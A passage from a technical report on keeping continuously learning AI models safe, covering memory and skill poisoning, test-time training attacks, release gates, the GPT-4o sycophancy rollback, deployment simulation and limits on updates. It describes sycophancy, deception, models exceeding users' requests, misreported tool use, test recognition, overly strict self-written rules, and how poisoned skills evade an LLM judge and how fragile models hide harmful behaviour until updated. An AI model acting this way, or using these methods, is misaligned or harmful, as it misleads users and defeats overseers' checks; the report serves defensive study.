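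The study tested two safeguards. The first, a separate model that screened each incoming message, flagged all 100 sequences before the final request, on average at about the seventh message. The second, which comes from *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (2026), measures whether changes to the weights have made a fixed set of harmful answers easier for the model to predict. In a test on Qwen3-8B, it flagged none of the attacks, 73 of which had succeeded. When it was applied after every update instead, it flagged 80% of the attacks but also 81% of ordinary conversations.

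The detector probably failed because the damage was narrow. With the earlier conversation removed, the altered adapter raised success on the session's own final request from 1% to 8%, but only to 2.1% on other sessions' requests. A fixed set of test questions is unlikely to include the attacker's chosen subject. Screening the text before the model learns from it avoids this problem, although the attacks in this test contained openly harmful messages, which are the easiest to screen. Two other attacks that avoided such messages gained no consistent advantage from the updates.

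Discarding the adapter after each session protects other people but doesn't stop the attacker from getting a harmful answer. If the bank's programmers shared a lasting adapter, one dishonest contractor could also affect colleagues.

### Instructions planted in memory

Attackers can also target text memories, and some companies already do. Microsoft (2026) reviewed 60 days of email traffic and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, designed to plant promotional instructions in the memory of AI assistants. Many were behind buttons that offered to summarise a web page. Clicking one opened an assistant with a prefilled request that also told it to remember the company as a trusted source. The companies were ordinary businesses, including a security vendor.

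Microsoft counted attempts rather than successes, and says the effect varied between assistants and over time. Users can usually view and delete an assistant's memories, but a user who doesn't know about the planted instruction has no reason to check them.

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, found that agents designed to write and retrieve memories more readily were easier to exploit, and that existing defences against prompt injection did not cover attacks on memory. One likely reason is that a stored instruction may do nothing at first and take effect weeks later, when the page it came from is no longer in the input.

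### How poisoned experience becomes a skill

Some agents store facts and also write skills from records of past work. *When Experience Becomes Instruction* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when an attacker supplies some of those records. Its main target was SkillClaw, which combines many users' sessions into skills they all share. The attacker could contribute sessions but not edit the skills.

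In each trial, SkillClaw updated a spreadsheet skill using 30 records, three of them from the attacker. The attacker's records presented a harmful practice, such as turning off a safety check, as a normal part of the job. The practice appeared in the updated skill in 546 of 600 trials (91%), across six language models. With Trace2Skill, which analyses each record separately before combining the lessons, it appeared in 369 of 600 (61.5%).

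The attack's success depended heavily on the number of poisoned records. With 30 records in total, the attack succeeded in 5 of 25 trials when one was poisoned, in 21 when two were, and in all 25 when three were. With three poisoned records out of 100, it still succeeded in 22 of 25 trials. This resembles Souly and colleagues' finding that clean data does little to dilute poison, but the mechanism is probably different. A system that learns from experience has to ignore one-off events and keep recurring patterns, and three matching records look like a recurring pattern.

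Chen and colleagues checked only the text of the skills, not whether an agent would carry out the harmful step, and they left SkillClaw's optional quality checks off. Luo, Wang and Shu (2026) showed in *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* that an attacker needs only the access of an ordinary user who submits tasks.

Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillJack*, tested whether a safety check could catch such a skill. A language model acting as judge flagged 98.5% of the poisoned records, but only 11.4% of the skills that a system called SkillX wrote from them. In a second system, the rate fell from 100% to 44.4%. SkillX wrote about four skills from each record, and some may have been harmless, which could explain part of its drop. But the judge also seemed to rely on reassuring labels. In a smaller sample, it flagged 36.7% of skills when given only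 their content and 10% when also given their names and descriptions.

Deleting the poisoned records didn't remove the skills. The agent selected a harmful skill in 10 of 25 test tasks before the deletion and in 8 of 25 after it. The test was small and used one language model, and Ying and colleagues measured which skills the agent selected rather than the damage they caused. Still, deleting a source does nothing to a separate file written from it. The bank's password could survive in the same way if the assistant had copied it into a skill before the programmer deleted the chat.

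### Why summarising hides the source

A raw record shows who said what. It might show that a user opened a file from an unknown website, that the file contained an instruction to turn off a security check, and that the assistant followed it. After reading three such records, a system might write the skill "Turn off the security check before running the tests". The skill is shorter and more useful than the records, but it omits that the instruction came from an unknown website. The assistant will later read the skill as part of its own instructions, which it normally trusts more than a file from an unknown source.

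Promoting the website's text in this way breaks Biba's rules unless a trusted component checks it first, and rewording the text doesn't count as a check. A digital signature wouldn't help either because, as Chen and colleagues observe, the company's own system did produce the skill, so a check of its origin would pass.

The remedy is to keep a link from every skill to the records and users behind it. Chen and colleagues tested a rule that accepts a new practice only if at least three users from separate groups support it, no single source dominates, and the records don't look too alike. It blocked all 25 single-source attacks and accepted the one honest example tested. However, a patient attacker with several accounts could imitate independent users, which is also a weakness of the voting rules in the section on poisoning.

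### Readable text and checked text

Text has an advantage over weights because a person can open a skill and see what is in it. This helps only if a person or program reads the entry and has a way to tell whether it is right.

GitHub's agent memory stores each fact with references to the lines of code that support it, and the agent is told to check those lines before using the fact. When GitHub planted false memories that contradicted the code or cited irrelevant or missing lines, its agents caught and corrected them in every test case. Unused memories expire after 28 days.

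This works because the code provides an independent check. It would work less well for a memory such as "recommend this supplier", which code cannot confirm, or if someone who can edit the repository planted misleading code along with the memory. *MemPoison* (2026) also points out that checking each memory when the system writes it can miss memories that are harmless separately but dangerous together. For example, one memory might tell the assistant to save error logs in a shared folder, and another might tell it to publish that folder every night.

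Some bad rules look like good security. Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, studied a defence that writes new safety rules after seeing attacks. They hid an instruction to add an outsider to a private chat channel, and the agent obeyed it. The defence detected the harm but wrote a rule that also covered ordinary requests to add people. Success on these legitimate requests fell from 50 out of 50 to 18 out of 50, while the defence continued to block the original attack. In a second set of runs, the success rate was 52%.

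A reviewer might well have approved that rule, because it sounds cautious. Noor and Jiang did better by testing each proposed rule on invented legitimate requests before saving it. Of 25 proposed rules, 15 were already narrow enough, the system narrowed nine, and one stayed too broad. The attack works only if the agent first follows the hidden instruction, and three newer models didn't. But even without an attacker, the defence sometimes produced overly strict rules after misclassifying legitimate behaviour as harmful.

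### Smaller reach, more versions

Separate storage avoids some of the hardest choices in the earlier sections. The bank might refuse to let its code train a shared model but accept an adapter that only its own staff use. Three COBOL programmers at the bank could then correct their assistant without needing to outnumber other users, and an outside attacker would have to get past the bank's security before they could influence the adapter.

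Giving each customer a separate adapter avoids accidents that harm every customer at once, but it makes small failures routine and does not lower the average number of customers harmed. Suppose an assistant has 10,000 customers, and each update to a model or adapter has a 0.1% chance of introducing a serious fault. With one shared model, most updates harm nobody, but one in 1,000 harms all 10,000 customers. With 10,000 separate adapters, each round of updates harms about ten customers. The average is ten per round in both cases.

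Those small failures are also harder to find. A set of release tests that takes ten minutes on the shared model would take about 69 days of computing time to run on every adapter. A random sample of 100 adapters would have only about a 10% chance of including any of the ten faulty ones. A fault in a shared model produces complaints from many customers at once, whereas one customer's complaint about a strange adapter may look like a misunderstanding. Stored text creates the same problem, because two users with different memories are in effect using different systems. Pacchiardi and colleagues conclude that full testing after every step is impossible for general-purpose systems that learn separately for each user.

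A developer can reduce the number of versions by grouping customers, for example with one adapter for all banks. Testing that adapter would take much less work than testing hundreds of separate ones, but a password typed at one bank could reach its competitors.

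## Testing, releasing and withdrawing frequent updates

A developer with one shared model has only one new version to test at a time, but an update every five hours leaves little time to test it. The developer therefore relies mostly on automatic tests. If these miss a fault, the developer has to notice it while the model is in use and restore an earlier checkpoint.

### The steps of a release gate

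OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested and released ChatGPT updates that spring.

1. In offline tests, the new checkpoint answers fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics and coding, without any users.
2. Experienced staff use the model at length and judge whether its behaviour feels right. OpenAI calls these sessions "vibe checks".
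3. Safety tests cover malicious requests and sensitive subjects such as suicide and health. The most capable models also go through tests for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and testers inside and outside the company try to break their safeguards.
4. In an A/B test, a small share of users get the new version, and staff look at their ratings, their choices between answers and how they use the product.
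5. The developer rolls the model out to everyone in stages.
6. Staff monitor feedback and other signals from real use.
7. If something is wrong, the developer returns users to the earlier model.

The OpenAI tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The company also measured hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress.

Computers can run offline tests within a five-hour cycle, as Cursor does for Composer. Having experts try every checkpoint in that time is harder. Spending one hour on each would take 1,752 hours a year, about one full-time job, and would require someone to be available day and night. A developer could instead have experts examine one checkpoint a week, but users would then get about 33 others each week that no expert had tried.

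### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time. The update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users even when this was dishonest or bad for them. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

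The update combined several changes, including fresher data, changes to how the model used its memory of each user, and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A reward can lose influence without changing at all. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If *w* is the weight on approval, the totals are

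0.8 + 0.5*w* for the honest answer and 0.6 + 0.9*w* for the flattering one.

Training favours honesty when *w*, the weight on approval, is below 0.5 and flattery when it is above. If two changes each add 0.3 to *w*, only the combination crosses the threshold. These numbers are invented, but they show how two changes could each look safe and still cause trouble together.

Offline tests of the update generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly identified sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its release process included no test for it. OpenAI released the update on the basis of the good test results, despite the testers' unease.

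The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use and feedback had shown that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which it spread over about 24 hours to keep the service stable.

The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault. It relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had also been used as a reward in training, so a model that had learned to win approval would score well. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the incident, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. A trial of a few days has the same bias, because a user whose bad decision the model praised may not regret it until much later.

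The testers were the only source of evidence that didn't depend on users' approval or on someone having thought of the right test in advance. OpenAI now says overruling them was a mistake. But their doubts were vague, and OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. If that happens with one update in three, a rule that any unease blocks a release would hold up many good updates.

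The missing test is harder to excuse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* treats it as a sign that OpenAI released the update prematurely. This seems fair, because OpenAI had already discussed the fault and didn't need hindsight to test for it.

### What OpenAI has done since

After the incident, OpenAI promised to block a release over problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results are good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, improve its offline and A/B tests, give more weight to hands-on testing by experts, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. Finally, it said it would announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

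OpenAI has reported progress on several of these promises. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored GPT-5's answers for sycophancy during training and used the score as a reward signal. On an offline test where lower is better, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less among paying users.

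The result from real traffic is more convincing, but both results depend on an automatic grader to judge what is sycophantic. If the same kind of grader supplied both the reward and the measurements, some of the measured improvement could come from the model switching to flattery that the grader doesn't recognise.

In September 2026, OpenAI also withheld a model because of its behaviour, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked for without checking with them. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) adds that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this ability against unauthorised behaviour.

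In 2025, by contrast, OpenAI had mostly used its deception tests to track progress. The company has also moved some tests earlier. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes an alignment evaluation that could block even internal use of the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, likewise places alignment testing at internal deployment.

These decisions show that OpenAI will now act on bad test results about behaviour, but they concern major models, for which a delay of several weeks is acceptable. It is less clear whether OpenAI would also act on a tester's vague unease about a small update, as it promised to.

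### Replaying real conversations

The GPT-4o tests failed partly because nobody had written one for sycophancy. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes an OpenAI method that relies less on anticipating each problem. The researchers take real conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then looks for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour and counts instances of known kinds to forecast how often they will occur after release. Once the new model is released, the researchers repeat the count on real traffic to check the forecast.

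The test of the simulation covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. In 13 cases, a kind of forbidden content became at least 1.5 times more or less common. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, while OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts did so in seven.

Realistic conversations also make it harder for a model to recognise a test and behave differently. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of the sessions from each conventional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

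However, the method is least useful for small changes. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared it with assuming that each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour would stay as common as before. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 but no better on their main measure of accuracy. It did better where rates had changed by at least half, coming closer in 8 of 11 cases. A five-hour update would normally change behaviour much less than a new GPT model does, so the forecast might add little.

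The simulation can also be badly wrong. In "calculator hacking", a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for information. The simulation would have revealed this behavior in GPT-5.1 before release, but for GPT-5.4 it predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the real rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments.

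A coding assistant is harder to simulate than a chatbot because its commands change files. Letting an untested model run those commands on a customer's real systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, the researchers had another model imitate the tools' responses. A judge model mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when the imitating model could use the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

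Replayed conversations also have the gaps described in the section on choosing data. The ChatGPT experiments used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out enterprise customers. This test would probably miss a fault that appears only in a bank's old COBOL programs.

### How many conversations a trial needs

Rare faults take a lot of conversations to detect. Suppose the current checkpoint gives a dangerous answer in a share *p*₁ of conversations and the new one in a share *p*₂. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a test at the usual 5% significance level, each group in an A/B test needs about

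*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

conversations. For a rise from 1 to 2 bad answers in 10,000, this gives roughly 235,000 per group.

The table shows how long that takes if the coding assistant handles a million conversations a day (an invented figure) and the developer uses the new checkpoint for 1% of them, then compares these with another 1%.

| Rise in bad answers | Conversations per group | Length of trial |
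|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 | 6 hours |
| 1 to 2 in 1,000 | 23,500 | 2.4 days |
| 1 to 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 | 24 days |
| 1 to 2 in 100,000 | 2.35 million | 235 days |

Only the largest of these faults would show up in about one update cycle. Using all the other conversations as the comparison group reduces the number needed in the trial, but detecting a rise from 1 to 2 in 10,000 still takes about 158,000 trial conversations, or 16 days. Giving the new checkpoint to half of all users would shorten the trial to 11 hours, but it would also expose that half to the fault.

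The calculation also assumes that someone can recognise every bad answer. If an automatic grader wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000, false flags outnumber real faults by ten to one, and each group needs about 1.8 million conversations instead of 235,000. Replaying old conversations makes a sample of that size easier to reach, because the developer can generate as many replies as its computing budget allows without waiting for users, but those replies need the same grader.

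The two groups in a trial should run at the same time. Comparing this week's traffic with last week's would avoid the need for a separate group, but it can mislead. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more during a single deployment than from one deployment to the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain some of this.

### False alarms and slow losses

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate wrongly blocks one sound update in 20. A developer who retrains every quarter would see one such false alarm every five years. A developer who updates every five hours, or 1,752 times a year, would see about 88 a year, or one every four days. Blocking a sound update does little harm when another arrives five hours later, but someone has to investigate each alarm. Staff who find nothing wrong 88 times a year may start to approve blocked updates without looking closely.

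Adding tests increases the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, 64% of sound updates would fail at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). The developer could require stronger evidence from each test, but keeping the overall false-alarm rate near 5% would raise the number of conversations needed from 235,000 to about 448,000. Repeating a failed test and blocking the update only if it fails again would cut the 88 false alarms to about four, but would also lower the chance of catching a real fault from 80% to 64%.

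Losses too small to detect in any single comparison can add up, so each checkpoint also needs comparing with a fixed reference (see the section on drift). Suppose each update lowers the refusal rate by 0.1 percentage points, which adds up to 10 points in three weeks. The developer checks each update with 10,000 test questions, of which the model correctly refuses about 90%. Two equally good checkpoints would often differ by half a point by chance, so the 0.1-point loss would go undetected in every comparison with the previous version.

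After 12 updates, the model would be 1.2 points below the reference, a gap that a test with the same 10,000 questions would detect about 80% of the time. The developer would therefore probably notice the loss within two and a half days instead of missing it indefinitely.

If the developer quietly replaces the fixed reference with a recent checkpoint whenever an alarm is inconvenient, the slow loss can continue, so a person should have to approve each change of reference. Testing hundreds of checkpoints on the same questions will also favour those that happen to do well on those questions, so the developer needs a second set of questions that it uses rarely and keeps out of the training data.

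A developer can also limit continuous learning to a part of the product that is easier to check. When GPT-5 launched, OpenAI continuously trained its router, the component that decides which model answers each request, on signals such as when users switched models. A badly trained router can send a hard question to a weak model, but it doesn't change how that model would answer.

### What a rollback leaves behind

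If a developer updates a model every five hours and finds a fault 48 hours after the update that caused it, nine or ten later checkpoints already build on the faulty one. The developer can return to the checkpoint before the fault and lose two days of improvements, or train the latest checkpoint to stop the bad behaviour, which may not remove the cause. The GPT-4o update lasted about five days from the start of the rollout to the end of the rollback. At one update every five hours, about 24 checkpoints would have followed it.

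The training loop has to stop during a rollback. Otherwise, a new checkpoint trained from the faulty one could go live while engineers are still restoring the earlier version. A rollback that takes 24 hours spans nearly five training cycles.

Changing the system prompt is faster than a rollback, so OpenAI was able to do it on the Sunday night. The GPT-5 system card notes that such changes affect a model's outputs less than further training does. They are therefore better for limiting harm during a rollback than for replacing the rollback.

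After the developer restores the earlier weights, the log still contains two days of conversations with the faulty model, including some users' approval of it. If the developer trains on those conversations again, the fault may return. Even the harmless conversations are off-policy for the restored checkpoint.

A rollback can also undo other corrections. If the bank had asked the developer to delete its password the day before, and the developer had retrained a checkpoint without it, restoring an older checkpoint might bring the password back. It might also bring back a security flaw that a recent update had trained the assistant to avoid. Before restoring a checkpoint, the developer needs to know which data the checkpoint was trained on and what later updates corrected, so it should store the provenance records described earlier with the weights.

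Keeping every checkpoint may be impractical. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, so a year of five-hour checkpoints would need about 3,500 terabytes. A developer could keep every checkpoint for a week, then only one from each week. If a fault were discovered late, rolling back to a weekly checkpoint might lose several extra days of learning.

### Why passing a test doesn't cover the next update

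The release gate tests only the current checkpoint. In the ICML paper *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved that no amount of testing from the outside can guarantee that a model will still be safe after one more small, harmless update.

They start with a set *O* of forbidden pairs, each consisting of an input and an output that the model must not give, such as a request for bomb-making instructions and a reply that provides them. A model *f* with weights θ is aligned in the static sense if

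*f*(*x*; θ) ≠ *y* for every pair (*x*, *y*) in *O*.

An update on a dataset *V* changes the weights to

θ₊ = θ − α∇*L*(θ; *V*),

where *L* is the training loss and α is the size of the step. The model is robust to *V* if it still avoids every forbidden pair after one such update, whatever the step size. A black-box test is one in which the tester can see only inputs and outputs, not weights.

The proof relies on different sets of weights computing exactly the same function. For example, if a tiny network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, weights of 1 and 1 give the same output for every input as weights of 20 and 0.05. When both versions are trained for one step, with a step size of 0.01, on an example whose input is 1 and whose correct output is 0, each weight changes in proportion to the other weight in its network. The small weight in the second version therefore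 changes a lot.

| | Equal weights | Unequal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weights before | 1 and 1 | 20 and 0.05 |
| Output for an input of 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weights after | 0.99 and 0.99 | 19.9995 and −0.15 |
| Output for an input of 1 | 0.98 | −3.00 |

No test of inputs and outputs could have told these two networks apart before the update. In a larger network, the weights form two matrices, *W*₁ and *W*₂, and the output is *W*₂*W*₁*x*. For any invertible matrix *A*, replacing *W*₁ with *AW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*A*⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, because

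*W*₂*A*⁻¹*AW*₁*x* = *W*₂*W*₁*x*.

But *A* does affect the gradient. Bakman and colleagues proved that someone who knows the update in advance can choose *A* so that the network gives a chosen forbidden output after one step. The update data can be harmless, but the network's internal representation of them must overlap slightly with that of the forbidden input. They also proved that the number of forbidden outputs someone can hide this way can grow in proportion to the number of spare weights.

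The researchers then used a different method to build fragile versions of two small chat models, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. They trained each model both to refuse harmful requests with its current weights and to answer them with the weights it would have after one update on 32 ordinary examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions. The table shows how often the models responded safely to a separate set of harmful requests, before and after one update on various harmless data.

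| Data used for the update | Llama | Fragile Llama | Mistral | Fragile Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5% | 95.4% | 85.2% | 94.8% |
| The same 32 Alpaca examples | 97.3% | 8.5% | 80.9% | 4.4% |
| Other Alpaca examples | 97.3% | 9.4% | 85.1% | 23.2% |
| Dolly, another instruction set | 98.7% | 22.3% | 78.8% | 8.0% |
| Mathematics problems | 97.5% | 92.3% | 78.6% | 85.3% |

Before the update, the fragile Mistral looked safer than the ordinary one, so a developer choosing between them by their test results would have picked the fragile one. Similar training could hide other behaviour. One update cut the fragile Llama's accuracy on trivia questions from 54.9% to 6.2%, because the model had learned to give dishonest answers. In another test, both fragile models went from revealing none of the facts they had supposedly forgotten to revealing all of them.

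Bakman and colleagues built these models to fail, and they don't claim that such extreme fragility commonly arises in normal training. Among their control models, the ordinary Llama barely changed and the ordinary Mistral lost at most 6.6 percentage points on these requests. The trick also failed with a step size ten times smaller, and updates from live feedback may well use small steps. So the result gives little reason to expect that the coding assistant's next update will suddenly make it dangerous.

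However many tests checkpoint 100 passes, the results alone can't guarantee that checkpoint 101 will be safe. The developer has to test checkpoint 101 or have another reason for confidence, such as knowledge of how the model was trained or a certified limit on what an update can change.

The deliberate attack is also a realistic concern for a developer that builds its assistant on another company's downloaded weights. That company, or an intruder there, could prepare a model that passes every test but fails after its first fine-tuning. A user who can only rate answers has no such control over training. Bakman and colleagues leave attacks through poisoned data to future work.

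Before adopting such a model, the developer could run trial updates and test the results. A trial update on mathematics problems would not have revealed the fragile Llama's weakness, but one on Dolly would have. The developer's own production data would be best for these trials, because the model will later learn from similar data.

Developers can test a model after each update only if there is time before someone uses it again. Adapters that learn during a conversation change after every message, and the user expects a reply within seconds. For these systems, the developer has to decide in advance what an update may do.

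## Setting limits on updates in advance

Limits set in advance divide updates into those the developer may release without further approval and those that need a new examination. The coding assistant's developer might examine one checkpoint thoroughly in January, agree on how far later checkpoints may differ from it, and repeat the examination only when a checkpoint would exceed that limit. The limits have to block dangerous updates without blocking most of the useful ones.

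### A safe region of weights

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, limit the weights themselves. They start with a model that already meets some requirement, such as a minimum accuracy on a task. Let φ(θ, *x*, *y*) be 1 if a model with weights θ gives the wrong answer to example *x* and 0 if it gives the right answer, *y*. If δ is the highest acceptable error rate, they look for a region *T* of possible weights, containing the current ones, in which

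E[φ(θ′, *x*, *y*)] ≤ δ for every θ′ in *T*.

Any update that keeps the weights inside *T* preserves the required accuracy, regardless of the training method or data, even if the data was poisoned.

A region containing only the current weights would satisfy the definition but allow no learning, so the region should be as large as possible. Finding the largest one is impractical. The method therefore uses boxes, which give each weight a lower and an upper limit.

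1. They run test examples through the network using each weight's whole range instead of a single value. This gives a range for each output that is certain to include the output of every model in the box.
2. They score the least favourable outputs in those ranges.
3. They widen the box, with a penalty that pushes it back if the worst case breaks the requirement.
4. They check the finished box against the exact requirement, because the search uses a smooth approximation of accuracy.
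5. During later training, they move any weight that leaves its range back to the nearest limit.

The two tiny networks from the previous section, which gave identical outputs until they were updated, illustrate the effect. Suppose the output for an input of 1 must stay between 0.5 and 1.5, and the box allows the same change to both weights in a network.

| | Equal weights | Unequal weights |
|---|---|---|
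| Weights before the update | 1 and 1 | 20 and 0.05 |
| Safe change to each weight | 0.22 | 0.024 |
| Weights the update would produce | 0.99 and 0.99 | 19.9995 and −0.15 |
| Weights after applying the limits | 0.99 and 0.99 | 19.9995 and 0.026 |
| Output without limits | 0.98 | −3.00 |
| Output with limits | 0.98 | 0.52 |

The safe box is calculated from the weights, so its size reveals the difference between the networks before the update. The box doesn't move, so small changes can't add up to a large one over hundreds of updates. If the developer later wants to protect a second task, the weights must stay inside the boxes for both tasks, which leaves less room to learn.

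The guarantee depends on having enough test examples. With *N* fresh examples and an accepted chance β of being wrong, the worst error rate measured in the box must be below δ by at least

√(ln(1/β) / 2*N*).

For β = 1%, this margin is 4.8 percentage points with 1,000 examples and 1.5 points with 10,000. The examples must also come from the same source as the requests the developer wants to protect. If users start asking about a new programming language, the guarantee doesn't cover those questions, even though such changes are a main reason to update the model.

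### How far the guarantee reaches

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified changes to every layer only in small networks. The largest of these recognised handwritten digits and had, by a rough count, well under 100,000 weights. For photographs, they used ResNet18, which has about 11 million weights, but after the first task they trained and certified only the classifier at its end.

Their language experiments used embedding models from OpenAI and other companies to turn each text into a list of numbers. They kept these models frozen and trained a single layer on top to detect hate speech or classify text as positive or negative. OpenAI's model produces 3,072 numbers by default, so with two possible labels that layer has about 6,000 weights. The hate-speech classifiers often kept a substantial guaranteed accuracy on the original dataset while learning a new one, though sometimes with slightly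 lower accuracy on the new data.

A box can be safe but prevent the model from learning the next task. In one experiment with digits, accuracy on the second task rose from 20% to 73% when the researchers used a small sample from that task to decide which weights needed room to change. Developers therefore benefit from knowing roughly what the model will need to learn in the next update, which is hard to predict when users decide what to ask.

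A model with a trillion weights is more than 100 million times larger than that 6,000-weight layer. Depth adds to the difficulty because uncertainty grows from layer to layer. In the example above, two weights of 1 could each move by 22% before the output might exceed 1.5, but in a chain of 100 such weights, each could move by only about 0.4%. The method also assumes that all weights take their worst values at once, which makes the calculated ranges wider than necessary, especially in deep and wide networks. The researchers expect the early layers of a deep network to end up effectively frozen.

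A program must also be able to calculate the requirement. This is easy for a classifier with known answers, but much harder for a requirement like "does not introduce security holes", particularly when the model writes thousands of tokens that each depend on the earlier ones. For now, the method would suit a small component of the product, such as a filter for abusive requests, better than the coding model itself.

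### Limits on changes in behaviour

A cheaper approach is to limit how far the model's outputs may differ from those of a fixed reference model. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = E[log (π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*))],

where π is the new model and π₀ is the reference. The average is over users' prompts *x* and the new model's responses *y*. It is zero if the two models always give the same probabilities.

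In reinforcement learning, developers often discourage large changes by subtracting a multiple of this divergence from the reward, but a high enough reward can still outweigh the penalty. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues similarly argue that penalizing changes to important weights can reduce forgetting but offers no guarantee. A cap is stricter, because the developer rejects any checkpoint whose divergence exceeds a chosen limit *K*.

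A cap does guarantee something. If the reference model shows some behaviour in a share *q* of responses and the new model shows it in a share *p*, then on the same mix of prompts

*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)] ≤ *K*.

The table gives the highest rate that this allows.

| Rate in the reference model | Highest rate with *K* = 0.01 | Highest rate with *K* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.5% | 69% |
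| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 22% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2% | 12% |

The limit applies to whole responses. For a response of 500 tokens, *K* = 1 allows an average of only 0.002 per token, so the two models would usually seem almost identical. Yet a dangerous answer that the reference model gives once in 100,000 responses could come to appear in one in eight. Ordinary training is unlikely to concentrate all the permitted change in one bad behaviour, but an attacker would try to make it do so.

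Averaging over prompts can also hide a backdoor. Suppose a trigger appears in one request in 100,000, and poisoning raises the probability of a malicious answer to that request from one in a million to almost 1. The divergence on that request is about 13.8, but it adds only 0.00014 to the average. The developer also has to estimate the average from a sample of prompts, which may not include the trigger.

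Nor does a cap show how the model will respond to its next update, because it compares only outputs.

### Change plans for medical devices

Regulators face a similar problem with medical software. In the United States, a manufacturer must generally get authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A 2022 law lets manufacturers get a plan for such changes approved in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), reissued in August 2025, explains what the plan should contain. The last column of the table shows a hypothetical plan of this kind for the coding assistant.

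| Part of the plan | Contents | Coding assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes planned and the performance expected | Retrain on accepted edits to improve suggestions in Python |
| Modification protocol | Rules for handling data, retraining, testing and releasing updates, with pass marks set beforehand | Which accounts' data to use, which tests to pass and when to roll back |
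| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how to reduce the risks | How retraining might weaken refusals, and which test would detect this |

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without another submission. This includes changes that software makes automatically, which the guidance calls "continuous learning". The manufacturer will probably need a new authorisation before making a significant change that is outside the plan or doesn't follow the agreed protocol. If it breaks the plan, the FDA may seize the device or seek an injunction.

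An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 with a plan for future modifications.

The system also makes it harder for a series of changes to move the standard of comparison. Many devices reach the US market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change plan, the FDA requires comparison with the version it authorised before any changes were made under the plan. A modified version can become the standard only after the agency clears it in a later submission. This is similar to testing each model checkpoint against a fixed reference. Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance On AI For Medical Devices* (2025) adds that manufacturers should assess the effects of planned changes individually and together.

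This approach works best when the manufacturer knows what it wants to change. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) notes that the FDA recommends that each plan include only a "limited number" of specific modifications. For example, a manufacturer could plan to support a new ultrasound probe. The coding assistant's developer can specify how it will retrain the model and which tests a checkpoint must pass, but it can't list everything the model will learn from users' reactions over a year.

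### Continued learning under the EU AI Act

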